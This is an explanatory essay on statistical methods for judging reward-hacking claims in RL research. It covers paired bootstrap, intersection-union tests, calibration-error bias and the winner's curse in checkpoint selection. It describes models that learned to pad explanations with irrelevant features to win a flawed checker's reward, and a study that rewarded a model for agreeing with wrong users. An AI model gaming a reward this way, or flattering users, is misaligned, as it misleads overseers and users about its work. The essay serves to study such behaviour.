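The experiment uses gates, which are programs that allow or block an AI agent's actions, such as sending an email. Each request to a gate has ten features, including the tool, the destination and the user's role, with 124,416 possible combinations of values. A language model receives the request, the gate's rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision. A pattern-matching program then lists the features the explanation cites.

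Suppose a gate blocks every request that sends credentials to a public website. For such a request, the credentials and the destination together are a sufficient reason for the decision, because no change to the other eight features could reverse it. The reason is minimal if neither feature is sufficient on its own. A computer can find every minimal sufficient reason by running the gate on all combinations of features.

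The true reward combines two measures:

- Precision = the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason.
- Recall = the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites, for whichever reason gives the highest share.

The reward is their F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. In the example, citing only the credentials and the destination gives an F1 of 1. Citing all ten features keeps recall at 1 but lowers precision to 0.2, so F1 drops to 0.33.

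The flawed checker measures only how sufficient the cited features are for the decision. It gives both explanations full marks, so a model can score well by citing features that had nothing to do with the decision. Arunkumar and colleagues call this padding. One explanation from late in training cited eight features, but only three mattered. Its true reward was 0.55, and the checker gave it 1.00.

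The true reward is exact only if the pattern-matching program reads explanations correctly. The researchers checked the program with a language model but not with human readers.

### A measured loss and a missing starting score

The researchers took Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model already trained on example explanations, and trained it for 150 RL steps against the flawed checker. They tested it on 96 episodes, 24 from each of four gates it had not seen in training. Each episode was one request and one gate's decision. Decoding was greedy, so each model produced one fixed explanation per episode.

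The target fell from 0.731 (standard error 0.020) to 0.667 (0.018), a loss of 0.064. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the loss is √(0.020² + 0.018²), or 0.027, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.011 to 0.117. Both models explained the same decisions, so a paired interval would probably be narrower. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, it would run from about 0.027 to 0.101.

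The proxy ended at 0.940 on the same episodes, but the paper does not state the starting model's score under this checker. The only starting proxy score it gives, 0.884, comes from a language-model judge instead. Without a starting score from the same checker, nobody can calculate the proxy gain or its interval.

The final proxy score is 0.209 above the starting model's true reward, so the proxy rose only if the checker overrated the starting model by less than that. In a separate audit, the checker overrated a set of specially written explanations by 0.185 on average. If it overrated the starting model by the same amount, the proxy gain would be only 0.024.

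The training results are indirect evidence of a larger proxy gain. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 during training, and the proxy reached 1.000 on the training requests. But that score can't replace the 0.940 from the 96 held-out episodes, where the target score was 0.667. Using it would overstate the gap between proxy and target as 0.333 instead of 0.273.

### Resampling four scores together

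With both models' scores for every episode, one bootstrap can produce intervals for the proxy gain, the target loss and the change in the gap:

1. For each episode, record four scores: the starting model's proxy and target, and the trained model's proxy and target.
2. Draw 24 episodes with replacement from each gate, keeping each episode's four scores together.
3. Compute the proxy gain, the target loss and their sum, which is the change in the gap.
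4. Repeat the second and third steps 10,000 times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each quantity.

Keeping the four scores together preserves the correlation, r, between the estimated proxy change and the estimated target change. The standard error of the change in the gap depends on it:

SE(gap change)² = SE(proxy)² + SE(target)² − 2r × SE(proxy) × SE(target)

Suppose the standard errors are 0.020 for the proxy gain and 0.027 for the target loss. The standard error of the change in the gap is then 0.024 if r is 0.5, 0.034 if r is zero and 0.041 if r is −0.5. Resampling the proxy and the target separately would give 0.034 in every case. Adding the ends of the two separate intervals would give too wide an interval unless r is −1.

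Resampling episodes within each gate gives an interval for new requests at these four gates. If losses differ more between gates than between requests at the same gate, the interval is too narrow for a claim about gates in general. By the design-effect formula, an intra-cluster correlation of only 0.05 would increase the standard error enough to make the target loss 1.6 standard errors instead of 2.4. The usual remedy is to resample whole gates, but four are too few for a reliable interval. A two-sided sign-flip test with four gates cannot give a p-value below 0.125.

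### The same reward with another seed

Arunkumar and colleagues also trained two control models on the exact true reward that differed only in random seed. The controls ended at 0.838 and 0.905, a difference of 0.067, which is slightly larger than the target loss in the main run.

The two controls differ by 2.7 standard errors if the choice of episodes is the only source of chance. A test that resamples episodes would correctly show that one control is better than the other on requests like these, although both learned from the same reward. Similarly, the interval of 0.011 to 0.117 shows only whether this trained model is worse than the starting model. The gap between the controls is relevant instead to whether training against the flawed checker would lower the target again with another seed.

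A second run against the flawed checker ended at 0.639, a loss of 0.092. The two losses average 0.078, but with only two runs the t-interval extends from −0.10 to 0.26. The five rewards that the researchers trained with two seeds give a better estimate of the variation between seeds. The two runs in each pair differed by 0.067, 0.038, 0.035, 0.030 and 0.028, so the pooled standard deviation between runs is 0.030. If that standard deviation holds for every reward, the interval for the average loss on these 96 episodes is about 0.02 to 0.13.

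This is reasonable evidence that the loss would recur with other seeds. Every run began from the same starting model, so the evidence does not show whether the loss would recur if the supervised training that produced that model were repeated.

### Loss from the start and damage against a control

The starting model is the right comparison for the claim that a model got worse. To measure the damage from the flawed checker, the researchers instead compared its runs with the controls, defining damage as the control's final true reward minus the other model's. The next table uses the average of the two controls, 0.871, and calculates the standard errors without pairing. A negative loss is an improvement.

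| Reward used in training | Final target | Loss from the start | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed checker, first seed | 0.667 | 0.064 (2.4 SE) | 0.204 |
| Flawed checker, second seed | 0.639 | 0.092 (3.3 SE) | 0.232 |
| Recall only | 0.692 | 0.039 (1.5 SE) | 0.179 |
| Correct decision only | 0.714 | 0.017 (0.5 SE) | 0.158 |
| Exact reward with 5% noise | 0.821 | −0.090 (−3.6 SE) | 0.051 |
| Exact reward with 30% noise | 0.641 | 0.090 (2.7 SE) | 0.230 |

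In the noisy runs, each feature had a 5% or 30% chance of switching between cited and not cited before the checker scored the explanation. With 5% noise, the model improved on the starting model but still had positive damage, because it improved less than the controls did. In the main run, 0.140 of the 0.204 damage was missed improvement and 0.064 was decline. Calling all 0.204 a target loss would make the decline look about three times as large as it was.

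Identifying hacking requires the proxy as well as the target loss. Training with 30% noise lowered the target by about as much as training with the flawed checker did, but the noisy checker tended to underrate the model's explanations. Arunkumar and colleagues attribute the loss from noisy training to a diluted learning signal, not to exploitation.

Measuring a change from the start of training also doesn't identify its cause. *High prevalence of potential biases threatens the interpretation of trials*, a review of medical research, notes that patients may change during a trial for reasons other than the treatment. In RL, training on any reward could alter the model's writing style in a way that affects the target. Comparing two runs that differ only in the reward removes such shared effects, although each reward needs several seeds.

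The comparison has to be direct. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, criticize testing each group against its own starting point and then comparing which changes are significant. In one of their simulations, two groups of 30 improved by the same true amount, and each test had 75% power. In 37% of 10,000 trials, one group's improvement was significant and the other's was not. If each test has power P, this happens with probability 2P(1 − P), which reaches 50% when P is one half.

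In the table, the flawed checker's first run has a significant loss from the starting score and the decision-only run does not, but this doesn't show that the two runs differ. Their final scores are 0.047 apart, or 1.6 standard errors, which is within noise without the paired data.

### How often chance produces the pattern

Even if training changed neither score, one study in four would show the proxy up and the target down when the two estimates are independent. For normally distributed estimates with correlation r, the probability is

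1/4 − arcsin(r)/(2π).

*Gaussian Probabilities and Expectation Propagation* (2011) gives a geometric reason. Each repeated study is a point on a plane, with the proxy change on the horizontal axis and the target change on the vertical axis, both in standard errors. When the estimates are independent, the points form a round cloud centred on zero, and a quarter of them fall in the lower-right quadrant, where the proxy is up and the target is down. Correlation stretches the cloud into an ellipse. Rescaling the plane to make the cloud round again turns the lower-right quadrant into a wedge with an angle of 90° minus the arcsine of r. Dividing this angle by 360° gives the formula.

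*Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms* (2026) states the version in which both changes are positive, which has a plus sign instead of the minus, and credits it to Sheppard (1899). According to *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010), Stieltjes proposed the result earlier.

| Correlation between the estimated changes | Chance of "proxy up, target down" |
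|---|---|
| −0.9 | 43% |
| −0.5 | 33% |
| 0 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 7% |

A researcher can estimate r from the episodes, because the correlation between the two average changes equals the correlation between the changes on single episodes. The sign of r isn't obvious for the access task. Citing more features of every kind tends to raise the proxy and lower precision, which pushes r toward negative values, but leaving out a feature that matters tends to lower both scores, which pushes r toward positive values.

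Researchers who test many rewards should expect to see the pattern by chance. The original experiment had 13 runs with imperfect checkers. If none of them had changed either score and r were zero, about three would still have shown a higher proxy and a lower target.

### Two one-sided tests

Wahi recommends reporting the two scores separately, and testing them separately also solves the problem of chance patterns. The researcher runs one test for a rise in the proxy and another for a fall in the target. Both are one-sided, because only a change in the stated direction supports the claim. The researcher claims a proxy gain with a target loss only if both p-values are below 0.05, so the p-value for the combined claim is the larger of the two. With the joint bootstrap, the corresponding rule requires the 5th percentiles of the proxy gain and the target loss to both be above zero.

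Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, which *Familial inference* (2022) traces to Berger (1982). Its null hypothesis is that the proxy did not rise, or the target did not fall, or both.

This rule doesn't need a stricter threshold for each test, because it requires both tests to pass. If the target did not really fall, a false claim requires the target test to pass by chance, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the proxy test to pass as well cannot raise that rate. The same argument applies if the proxy did not rise. A Bonferroni correction is for studies that would claim a result if any one of several tests passed, because each test then adds another chance of a false claim. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) explains that a researcher who needs every test to pass has only one opportunity to make the error.

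*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) applies the rule to online experiments. To show that a new version is not unacceptably worse on any of several measures, a company can test each measure at the ordinary significance level.

The rule's false-positive rate is often below 5%. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) notes that if neither effect exists and the tests are independent, both pass with probability 0.05², or 0.25%. When r is −0.5, the probability is about 1.2%. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* suggests that researchers may raise the significance threshold for each test to recover the lost power.

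Raising the target test's threshold to 10% would be a mistake in most RL studies. Training usually raises the proxy a lot, so the proxy test nearly always passes and the result depends on the target test alone. The false-claim rate is then close to that test's threshold, so a 10% threshold would allow up to 10% false claims. For the same reason, requiring a significant proxy gain usually reduces power only slightly.

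In the main run, the target loss is significant at the 5% level, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.009 in an unpaired test. If the 96 episodes are independent, it would still be significant at that level under the least favourable correlation between the models' scores. The proxy gain is untested because the starting score is missing. The run with the recall-only reward ended with a proxy score of 0.974, but its one-sided p-value for the target loss is about 0.07, so the loss isn't significant at the 5% level without the paired data.

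### When the target improves despite hacking

The two-part test covers only one form of reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. The proxy was a weak language-model judge's score for each answer against a list of criteria, and the target was the verdict of three stronger judges that used the same criteria. The proxy rose sharply, while the target rose much less and then levelled off.

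They also tested the medical model on HealthBench, a separate set of health questions. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, so the final model was still better than the starting model. Adding more questions would not turn this into a target loss relative to the starting model. A test against the step-200 model could find a loss, but it would have to account for choosing the peak after seeing the scores.

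Mahmoud and colleagues found the hacking by looking at individual criteria. In each training interval, they took the criteria that the weak judge had newly marked as met and counted those that all three stronger judges rejected. The rejected share, weighted by importance, rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions.

The result also depends on the choice of target. Even when the RL model was trained with a better judge, the strong judges preferred it when they used the criteria but preferred the starting model when they assessed overall quality without them. A bootstrap measures the uncertainty in either comparison but doesn't show which one measures the task. This is less of a problem in the access experiment because its target follows from the gate's rules.

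### Why shuffling both scores tests something else

A single sign-flip test that reverses each episode's proxy and target differences together cannot establish that the proxy rose while the target fell. It simulates data in which neither score changed, so a significant result shows only that at least one of them did.

The error can be large. Suppose the analyst measures the proxy gain and the target loss in standard errors and uses the smaller of the two as the test statistic. If the two estimates are independent, each exceeds 0.76 in about 22% of shuffles, and both do in 5% (0.22² ≈ 0.05), so the threshold for a 5% test is only 0.76 standard errors. Now suppose that training greatly raised the proxy and left the target unchanged. The proxy gain exceeds the threshold every time, and the target loss exceeds it by chance 22% of the time, so the test makes false claims at more than four times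 the intended 5% rate.

Using the change in the gap as the statistic has the same fault, because a large proxy gain can make the change significant without any target loss.

Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2016), in *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging*, distinguish testing whether any measure changed from testing whether every measure changed. Shuffling several measures together preserves the correlation between them, so it works well for the first test and for correcting for multiple tests. The second test has a different null hypothesis. The hacking pattern requires both a proxy gain and a target loss, so the analyst should compare each change with its own shuffled distribution and report the larger p-value.

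### Ten replications with smaller damage

Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote the training code in another framework and repeated the comparison in ten pairs of runs, each with one run on the flawed checker and one on the exact reward. The pairs differed in model, length of supervised training, numerical precision, number of trainable weights and seed.

The damage was positive in all ten pairs and more than two standard errors above zero in seven. If the reward made no difference and the pairs were independent, ten results in the same direction would have a two-sided p-value of 2/1,024, or 0.002. The count leaves out one unfavourable result. When the researchers continued a pair of runs on Phi-3.5-mini, a second language model, from 150 to 300 steps, the damage was −0.011 (standard error 0.037), which is within noise. The continued runs are not an independent eleventh pair.

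The size of the damage did not replicate. In the replications it ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 and averaged 0.070, compared with 0.218 over the two original runs. The published standard error for the original figure, 0.018, matches a calculation that uses only the errors over episodes, so it omits variation between seeds. Including the spread of 0.030 between runs would raise it to about 0.03, which is still too small to explain the discrepancy. The researchers tested several technical explanations, such as numerical precision and the number of trainable weights, but none accounted for the discrepancy.

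The runs show damage, in that training on the flawed checker gave worse results than training on the exact reward. They do not show target loss, which would mean that training made the models worse than they were, because the paper does not report the starting models' true reward in the new framework. The evidence for padding is more direct, because in every pair the model trained on the flawed checker cited more features than its control.

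The number of cited features matters because damage of this size can occur without padding. In one decision-only run, the proxy stayed close to its maximum, leaving the training algorithm little to reinforce. That run had damage of 0.094, almost the same as the 0.093 for the flawed checker with the same set-up and seed.

In one of the paper's explanations, the researchers make the mistake that Bland and Altman describe. With a weak Phi-3.5-mini starting model, the damage was 0.017 with a standard error of 0.039. After longer supervised training, it was 0.087 with a standard error of 0.031. The researchers conclude that the flawed checker does harm only once a model is competent enough. But the two figures differ by 0.070 with a standard error of 0.050, or 1.4 standard errors, so the change from non-significant to significant may be due to chance.

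A check on seeds has a similar weakness. The researchers ran seven rewards with two seeds each, and in all seven pairs the damage estimates differed by no more than two standard errors of the difference. The decision-only estimates, 0.019 and 0.094, passed even though one is about five times the other.

### Eighty episodes from real access policies

The researchers also tested the original models on 80 episodes, 16 from each of five real access policies. A separate language model identified the features that each explanation cited.

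| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before any training | 0.717 | 0.800 | 0.728 (0.65–0.80) |
| Starting model for RL | 0.701 | 0.880 | 0.746 (0.69–0.80) |
| Exact reward, first seed | 0.754 | 0.829 | 0.740 (0.68–0.79) |
| Flawed checker | 0.702 | 0.965 | 0.779 (0.73–0.82) |

The padding carried over to the new policies. The model trained on the flawed checker cited nearly every relevant feature, and a sign-flip test of its recall against the untrained model gave p < 0.001. Training on the exact reward raised precision from 0.717 to 0.754, but that change was within noise (p = 0.30).

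Compared with the model's starting point, precision was the same and recall was higher. F1, the basis of the true reward in the main experiment, was 0.033 higher, so the target loss on these policies is negative. Arunkumar and colleagues interpret the result as damage that the F1 score hid, but the figures support a narrower claim, that the habit of citing many features persisted.

The researchers also observe that all the F1 intervals overlap and conclude that no model stands out. Overlap is a poor way to judge whether models differ when they explained the same episodes, because each interval includes variation that the models share. Bland and Altman consider comparing separate intervals essentially the same error as comparing separate tests.

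A direct comparison with the starting model doesn't show a clear difference in F1 either. The changes for the five policies were −0.048, 0.128, 0.104, 0.042 and −0.062. Their average, 0.033, is smaller than its standard error of 0.039 when each policy counts as one observation. With only five policies, a two-sided sign-flip test can't give a p-value below 0.0625, even if all five changes are positive.

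## A calibration change too small for 1,000 questions

Overlapping intervals also affected the conclusions of a study on whether RL makes a language model overconfident. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, a single-author workshop paper, Sahoo (2026) rewarded a model for agreeing with users who were wrong (the proxy) and then measured its calibration (the target). A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident.

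### Training a model to agree

Sahoo compared three versions of Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters:

- The base model had no further training.
- The neutral model learned to imitate correct answers to 3,000 trivia questions.
- The sycophantic model had 750 steps of GRPO on the same questions. Each prompt suggested a wrong answer and invited the model to agree. The reward was +1 for agreeing, −1 for disagreeing and +0.2 for neither, with a bonus of up to 0.5 for words such as "definitely".

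The paper doesn't report how often the model agreed with wrong answers after training. Before training, the model corrected the user in two of three sampled prompts. Sahoo notes that the training loss grew, which shows that the model changed but not that it became more sycophantic. Without a measured proxy gain, the study could not have established reward hacking even if calibration had clearly worsened.

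The neutral model is also an imperfect control, because it differs from the sycophantic one in training method as well as reward.

### Expected calibration error

The test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from five subjects in MMLU, a broad exam for language models. Sahoo took the probabilities that the model gave to the options A to D, rescaled them to add up to 1, and used the highest as the model's confidence in its answer. The expected calibration error (ECE) then takes three steps:

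1. Sort the answers by confidence and divide them into bins. Sahoo used 11 bins of about 91 answers each.
2. In each bin, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, ignoring its sign.
3. Average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

Suppose two bins hold 50 answers each. In one, the average confidence is 0.50 and 24 answers are right, so the gap is 0.02. In the other, the average confidence is 0.90 and 40 are right, so the gap is 0.10. The ECE is 0.06. The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap, 0.10.

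| Model | ECE (95% bootstrap interval) | MCE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.097 (0.075–0.126) | 0.199 | 0.556 |
| Neutral | 0.099 (0.081–0.130) | 0.213 | 0.539 |
| Sycophantic | 0.103 (0.082–0.135) | 0.223 | 0.549 |

The sycophantic model's ECE was 0.006 higher than the base model's, and each interval was about 0.05 wide. Permutation tests gave p = 0.38 against the base model and p = 0.41 against the neutral one.

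### The title and the evidence

The paper's subtitle is "How Reward Hacking Breaks Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs", but the results do not support this claim. Sahoo reports in the abstract that the effect was not significant, calls for more seeds and larger tests in the limitations, and describes the differences in an appendix as indistinguishable from sampling variability. Sahoo uses "calibration collapse" to mean the state the trend points towards. But Sahoo also writes in the abstract of "consistent directional calibration degradation", presenting a difference within noise as a finding.

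The paper also offers the MCE as evidence. It rises by 0.014 from the base model to the neutral one and by another 0.010 to the sycophantic one. However, the MCE depends on a single bin of about 91 answers, whose accuracy has a standard error of about 0.05, so these rises are weak evidence. On a subset of 800 of the questions, the order of the base and sycophantic models reverses, with an MCE of 0.279 for the base model and 0.254 for the sycophantic one.

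Sahoo also tried to repair each model's calibration with matrix scaling, which fits a correction to the option probabilities on 200 questions and applies it to the other 800. Afterwards the sycophantic model had an ECE of 0.042 and the neutral model 0.037. Sahoo interprets the difference as lasting damage from the sycophantic reward. But the base model, which had no sycophantic training, had the highest ECE of the three, 0.060.

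The sycophantic model stayed above the neutral one when Sahoo used 10% to 50% of the questions to fit the correction, but the order reversed at 5%. These comparisons reuse the same questions and the same two trained models, so the ones that agree are not independent confirmations.

### Overlap and the interval of the difference

Sahoo argues that the change is within noise because the intervals overlap and the change is much smaller than their width. The conclusion is right, but anyone using this argument would also dismiss some real differences, even between models tested on separate questions.

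Suppose two independent scores each have a standard error of 1 point. Their 95% intervals extend 1.96 points each way, so they overlap until the scores are 3.92 points apart. The standard error of the difference is √2, or about 1.41 points, so the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once the scores are about 2.77 points apart. A 3-point difference is therefore significant even though the separate intervals overlap.

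Dividing the width of each published interval by 3.92 gives standard errors of about 0.013 for the base model and 0.0135 for the sycophantic one. Without pairing, the change has a standard error of 0.019 and a 95% interval from about −0.03 to +0.04. A change of 0.037 would have been significant, although the two models' intervals would have overlapped until the change reached about 0.05.

These figures imply a two-sided p-value of about 0.75. The published 0.38 is about half that, so it may be one-sided, although Sahoo describes the test as two-sided. The change is within noise with either p-value.

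### Swapping labels within each question

Both models answered the same 1,000 questions, but Sahoo's permutation test pooled all 2,000 answers and divided them at random into two groups, so a group could contain both models' answers to one question and neither answer to another. This adds variation that the real comparison doesn't have, since each model answered every question once.

When the models tend to succeed on the same questions, pooling makes the test too conservative. If their ECE estimates have a correlation of 0.5, a nominal 5% test gives false alarms only about 0.6% of the time and misses more real changes.

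A sign-flip test would preserve the pairing, but it needs a score for each question, and ECE exists only for a whole set of answers. The solution is to swap the models' labels within each question and recompute the ECE:

1. For each question, record both models' confidence and whether each was right.
2. Toss a coin for each question. On heads, swap the two models' records, moving confidence and correctness together.
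3. Sort each model's new set of answers into bins again, compute both ECEs and subtract.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 10,000 times and compare the observed change with the results.

*Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses this method on 900 social-media comments to compare classifiers by macro-F1, another score that is not a simple average over items. The method swaps predictions between models while keeping the correct labels fixed.

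The method extends to more than two models. *Measured or Real?* (2026) checks its intervals by randomly reassigning all the models' scores within each item, which makes the models equal while preserving the dependence between them. On MMLU, at least one interval falsely indicated a difference in 7.0% of 200 shuffles, which is consistent with the intended 5%.

Shuffling across groups can also make a test invalid rather than just cautious. *Discriminative calibration* (2023), a paper on checking Bayesian computations, found that shuffling labels across batches of related examples gave misleading p-values, while shuffling within each batch gave a valid test.

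Pairing probably wouldn't make Sahoo's result significant. The two accuracies differ by seven questions, so at least seven answers switched between right and wrong. Each switch adds to the variance of the change in ECE. By a rough calculation, a change of 0.006 would be significant only if about nine answers or fewer had switched, and training probably switched more than that.

### Why calibration error comes out too high

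A perfectly calibrated model still gets a positive ECE on a finite test. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) explain that confidence and accuracy in a bin always differ slightly by chance, and taking the absolute value prevents positive and negative differences from cancelling.

The next table gives estimates of this bias for a test like Sahoo's, with 1,000 questions in 11 equal bins. The estimates assume that every bin has the same true gap and an accuracy of about 55%, and that sampling errors are normally distributed.

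| True ECE | Average measured ECE | Average ECE in bootstrap resamples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.042 | 0.059 |
| 0.02 | 0.045 | 0.061 |
| 0.05 | 0.059 | 0.072 |
| 0.10 | 0.101 | 0.106 |

The last column is higher because the bootstrap treats the observed gaps as the true ones and adds a second layer of sampling error. The published intervals fit this pattern, with midpoints 0.0035 to 0.0065 above the measured ECEs, close to the 0.005 in the bottom row.

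At Sahoo's ECEs of about 0.10, the bias is small if the gaps are similar across bins, but it matters much more after matrix scaling. On 800 questions, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of 0.04 to 0.05, so the scores of 0.037 and 0.042 are no evidence that either model was still miscalibrated. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes a direct test for miscalibration. The analyst keeps the model's confidences, then repeatedly redraws the correct answers from the model's own probabilities and recomputes the ECE. If the measured ECE is typical of the recomputed values, it is consistent with perfect calibration.

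The bias is also a problem for intervals. In the top row of the table, nearly every resample gives an ECE well above zero, so the percentile interval excludes the true value. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error*, found that bootstrap intervals contained the true error too rarely when that error was small. They studied a version of ECE that squares the gaps, so their figures don't apply directly to Sahoo's. Their estimate for a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease was 4.52%. The bootstrap interval ran from 2.97% to 11.30%, which suggests miscalibration, while their own method gave 0 to 8.27%.

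Kumar and colleagues correct the bias by simulation. They redraw each bin's accuracy from a normal distribution centred on the observed accuracy, average the ECE over many redraws, and subtract from the measured ECE the amount by which this average exceeds it. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) suggests applying a correction inside every bootstrap resample, but says the coverage of the resulting intervals still needs study. Testing whether two models are interchangeable by swapping labels needs no correction, because the ECE has the same bias in every shuffle.

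Binning can also make the ECE too low. If a model is 10 points overconfident on half the answers in a bin and 10 points underconfident on the rest, the bin's gap is zero. Using more bins exposes such errors but leaves fewer answers in each, which increases the upward bias. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found that bins with equal numbers of answers, as Sahoo used, give less biased results than bins of equal width. Sahoo also tried 15 and 32 bins, and the order of the models didn't change, though the models could still rank differently on other questions.

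### What "within noise" leaves open

Sahoo's data are compatible with a fall in ECE of 0.03, no change, or a rise of 0.04 (about 40% of the base model's ECE). They therefore don't support concluding either that sycophantic training leaves calibration intact or that it destroys it.

An equivalence test can support the claim that a change is too small to matter. Before seeing the results, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest change that would be acceptable. For example, if a company sends only low-confidence answers to human reviewers, the margin could depend on how many extra errors it can tolerate among the answers that skip review. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one to reject a rise as large as the margin and one to reject a fall that large. If both p-values are below 0.05, the researcher can conclude that the models are equivalent within that margin. This is the same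 as checking that the 90% interval for the change lies entirely inside the margin.

The table applies a margin of 0.02, chosen here only for illustration, to Sahoo's change of 0.006. The result depends on the correlation between the two models' ECE estimates, which the paper doesn't report.

| Correlation | 95% interval for the change | 90% interval | Equivalent within 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.031 to 0.043 | −0.025 to 0.037 | Not shown |
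| 0.5 | −0.020 to 0.032 | −0.016 to 0.028 | Not shown |
| 0.9 | −0.006 to 0.018 | −0.004 to 0.016 | Yes |

A margin of 0.04 would give equivalence in every row, so the researcher has to fix the margin in advance. A suitable number is the tolerance Sahoo proposes, for another purpose, for how far ECE may rise during training. If only a rise matters, one test is enough, and the upper end of the 90% interval has to be below the tolerance.

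A change can also be both significant and equivalent. With a standard error of 0.002, the same change of 0.006 would have a 90% interval of about 0.003 to 0.009, so calibration would have worsened, but by less than the margin.

The upward bias in ECE can make an equivalence test too lenient. In the bias table, two models with true ECEs of 0.02 and 0.05 have measured ECEs that differ by only about 0.015 on average. With enough precision, their uncorrected scores would pass a test for equivalence within 0.02, although their true ECEs differ by 0.03. An equivalence claim about ECE therefore needs a bias correction as well as a margin. A claim about sycophantic training in general would also need more than Sahoo's single run.

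## Choosing the best checkpoint on a small test

Sahoo compared three finished models, but more often a researcher saves many checkpoints during a training run and reports the one with the best test score. If the test is small, that score is probably too high. In the practitioner's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes training a four-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, then ranking its checkpoints on about 36 questions per dataset. The checkpoint from step 750 scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions. On 500 questions per dataset, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%, and some neighbouring checkpoints swapped places in the ranking.

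Neither fall is surprising by itself. Near 50% accuracy, a score on 36 questions has a standard error of 8.3 points, so the falls of 11 and 7 points are about 1.3 and 0.8 standard errors. But Verma made falls more likely by picking the checkpoint for its high scores. If it had been picked at random, its scores would have been as likely to rise as to fall.

Changes in the test set-up may also have contributed. In a later evaluation, again with 500 questions per dataset, the best version of the model averaged 23.1% instead of 30.8%. Sampling error alone can't explain a gap that large. Verma lists possible causes, such as the rules for extracting answers, but has not established which figure is right.

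### How choosing creates a gain

Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 50%, and their errors on a test are independent. Each score is equally likely to be too high or too low, but the highest of the ten is nearly always too high. On average it is 1.54 standard errors above the true accuracy, or about 13 percentage points on a 36-question test.

The best checkpoint's score on a small test tends to be too high because of the winner's curse, which *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) traces to a 1971 study of auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that it affects any choice made by ranking uncertain estimates, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, quoted in the forum encyclopedia entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are equally good, and the highest estimate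 is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average.

The next table gives the average overstatement for equally good checkpoints with independent errors and a true accuracy of 50%.

| Checkpoints compared | In standard errors | 36 questions | 100 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.7 points | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12.8 | 7.7 | 3.4 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 17.0 | 10.2 | 4.6 |

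Real checkpoints differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead may be genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this case. When the selection questions are new, it reduces to

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, κ is the number of standard errors in the table, and h² is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences.

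If the true accuracies of ten checkpoints have a standard deviation of 2 points, then on 36 questions the top-scoring checkpoint appears about 13.2 points above the group's average, but only 0.7 points of that lead is real. On 500 questions it appears 4.6 points above the average, and 2.1 points are real. Using the larger test therefore exaggerates the lead less and results in a better choice of checkpoint. In a 2007 correction to their simulation results, Smith and Winkler confirm that the overstatement shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

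### Shared questions and similar checkpoints

Checkpoints from one run usually answer the same questions, so the errors in their scores are not independent. An unusually easy set of questions raises every score without favoring any one checkpoint. If the errors of every pair of checkpoints have correlation r, the overstatement of the best checkpoint's score is multiplied by √(1 − r). For ten checkpoints on 36 questions, it falls from 12.8 points to 9.1 if r is 0.5, to 5.7 if r is 0.8 and to 4.1 if r is 0.9.

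Neighbouring checkpoints are probably more alike than distant ones, so some pairs are more correlated than others. Saving checkpoints twice as often adds less to the overstatement than the first table suggests, because the extra checkpoints are nearly the same as those already saved.

Pairing also affects how many questions are needed to choose between checkpoints. Verma recommends 500 questions, because a score near 50% then has a margin of ±4.4 points, enough to resolve a 5-point gap. But that margin applies to a single score. The margin for the difference between two checkpoints is ±6.2 points if their errors are independent, and it falls to ±4.4 only when the correlation reaches 0.5.

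### Choosing on one half and scoring on the other

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the overstatement directly. They studied supervised fine-tuning rather than RL, using 75 completed training runs that had saved 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints each. The runs covered 24 configurations, which are combinations of model, training data and training method, mostly with three seeds each. For each run they used split-half selection:

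1. Split the test questions at random into two halves.
2. Find the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the first half.
3. Compute its gain over the final checkpoint separately on each half.
4. Swap the roles of the halves, repeat the second and third steps, and average the results.
5. Repeat with 200 random splits and average again.

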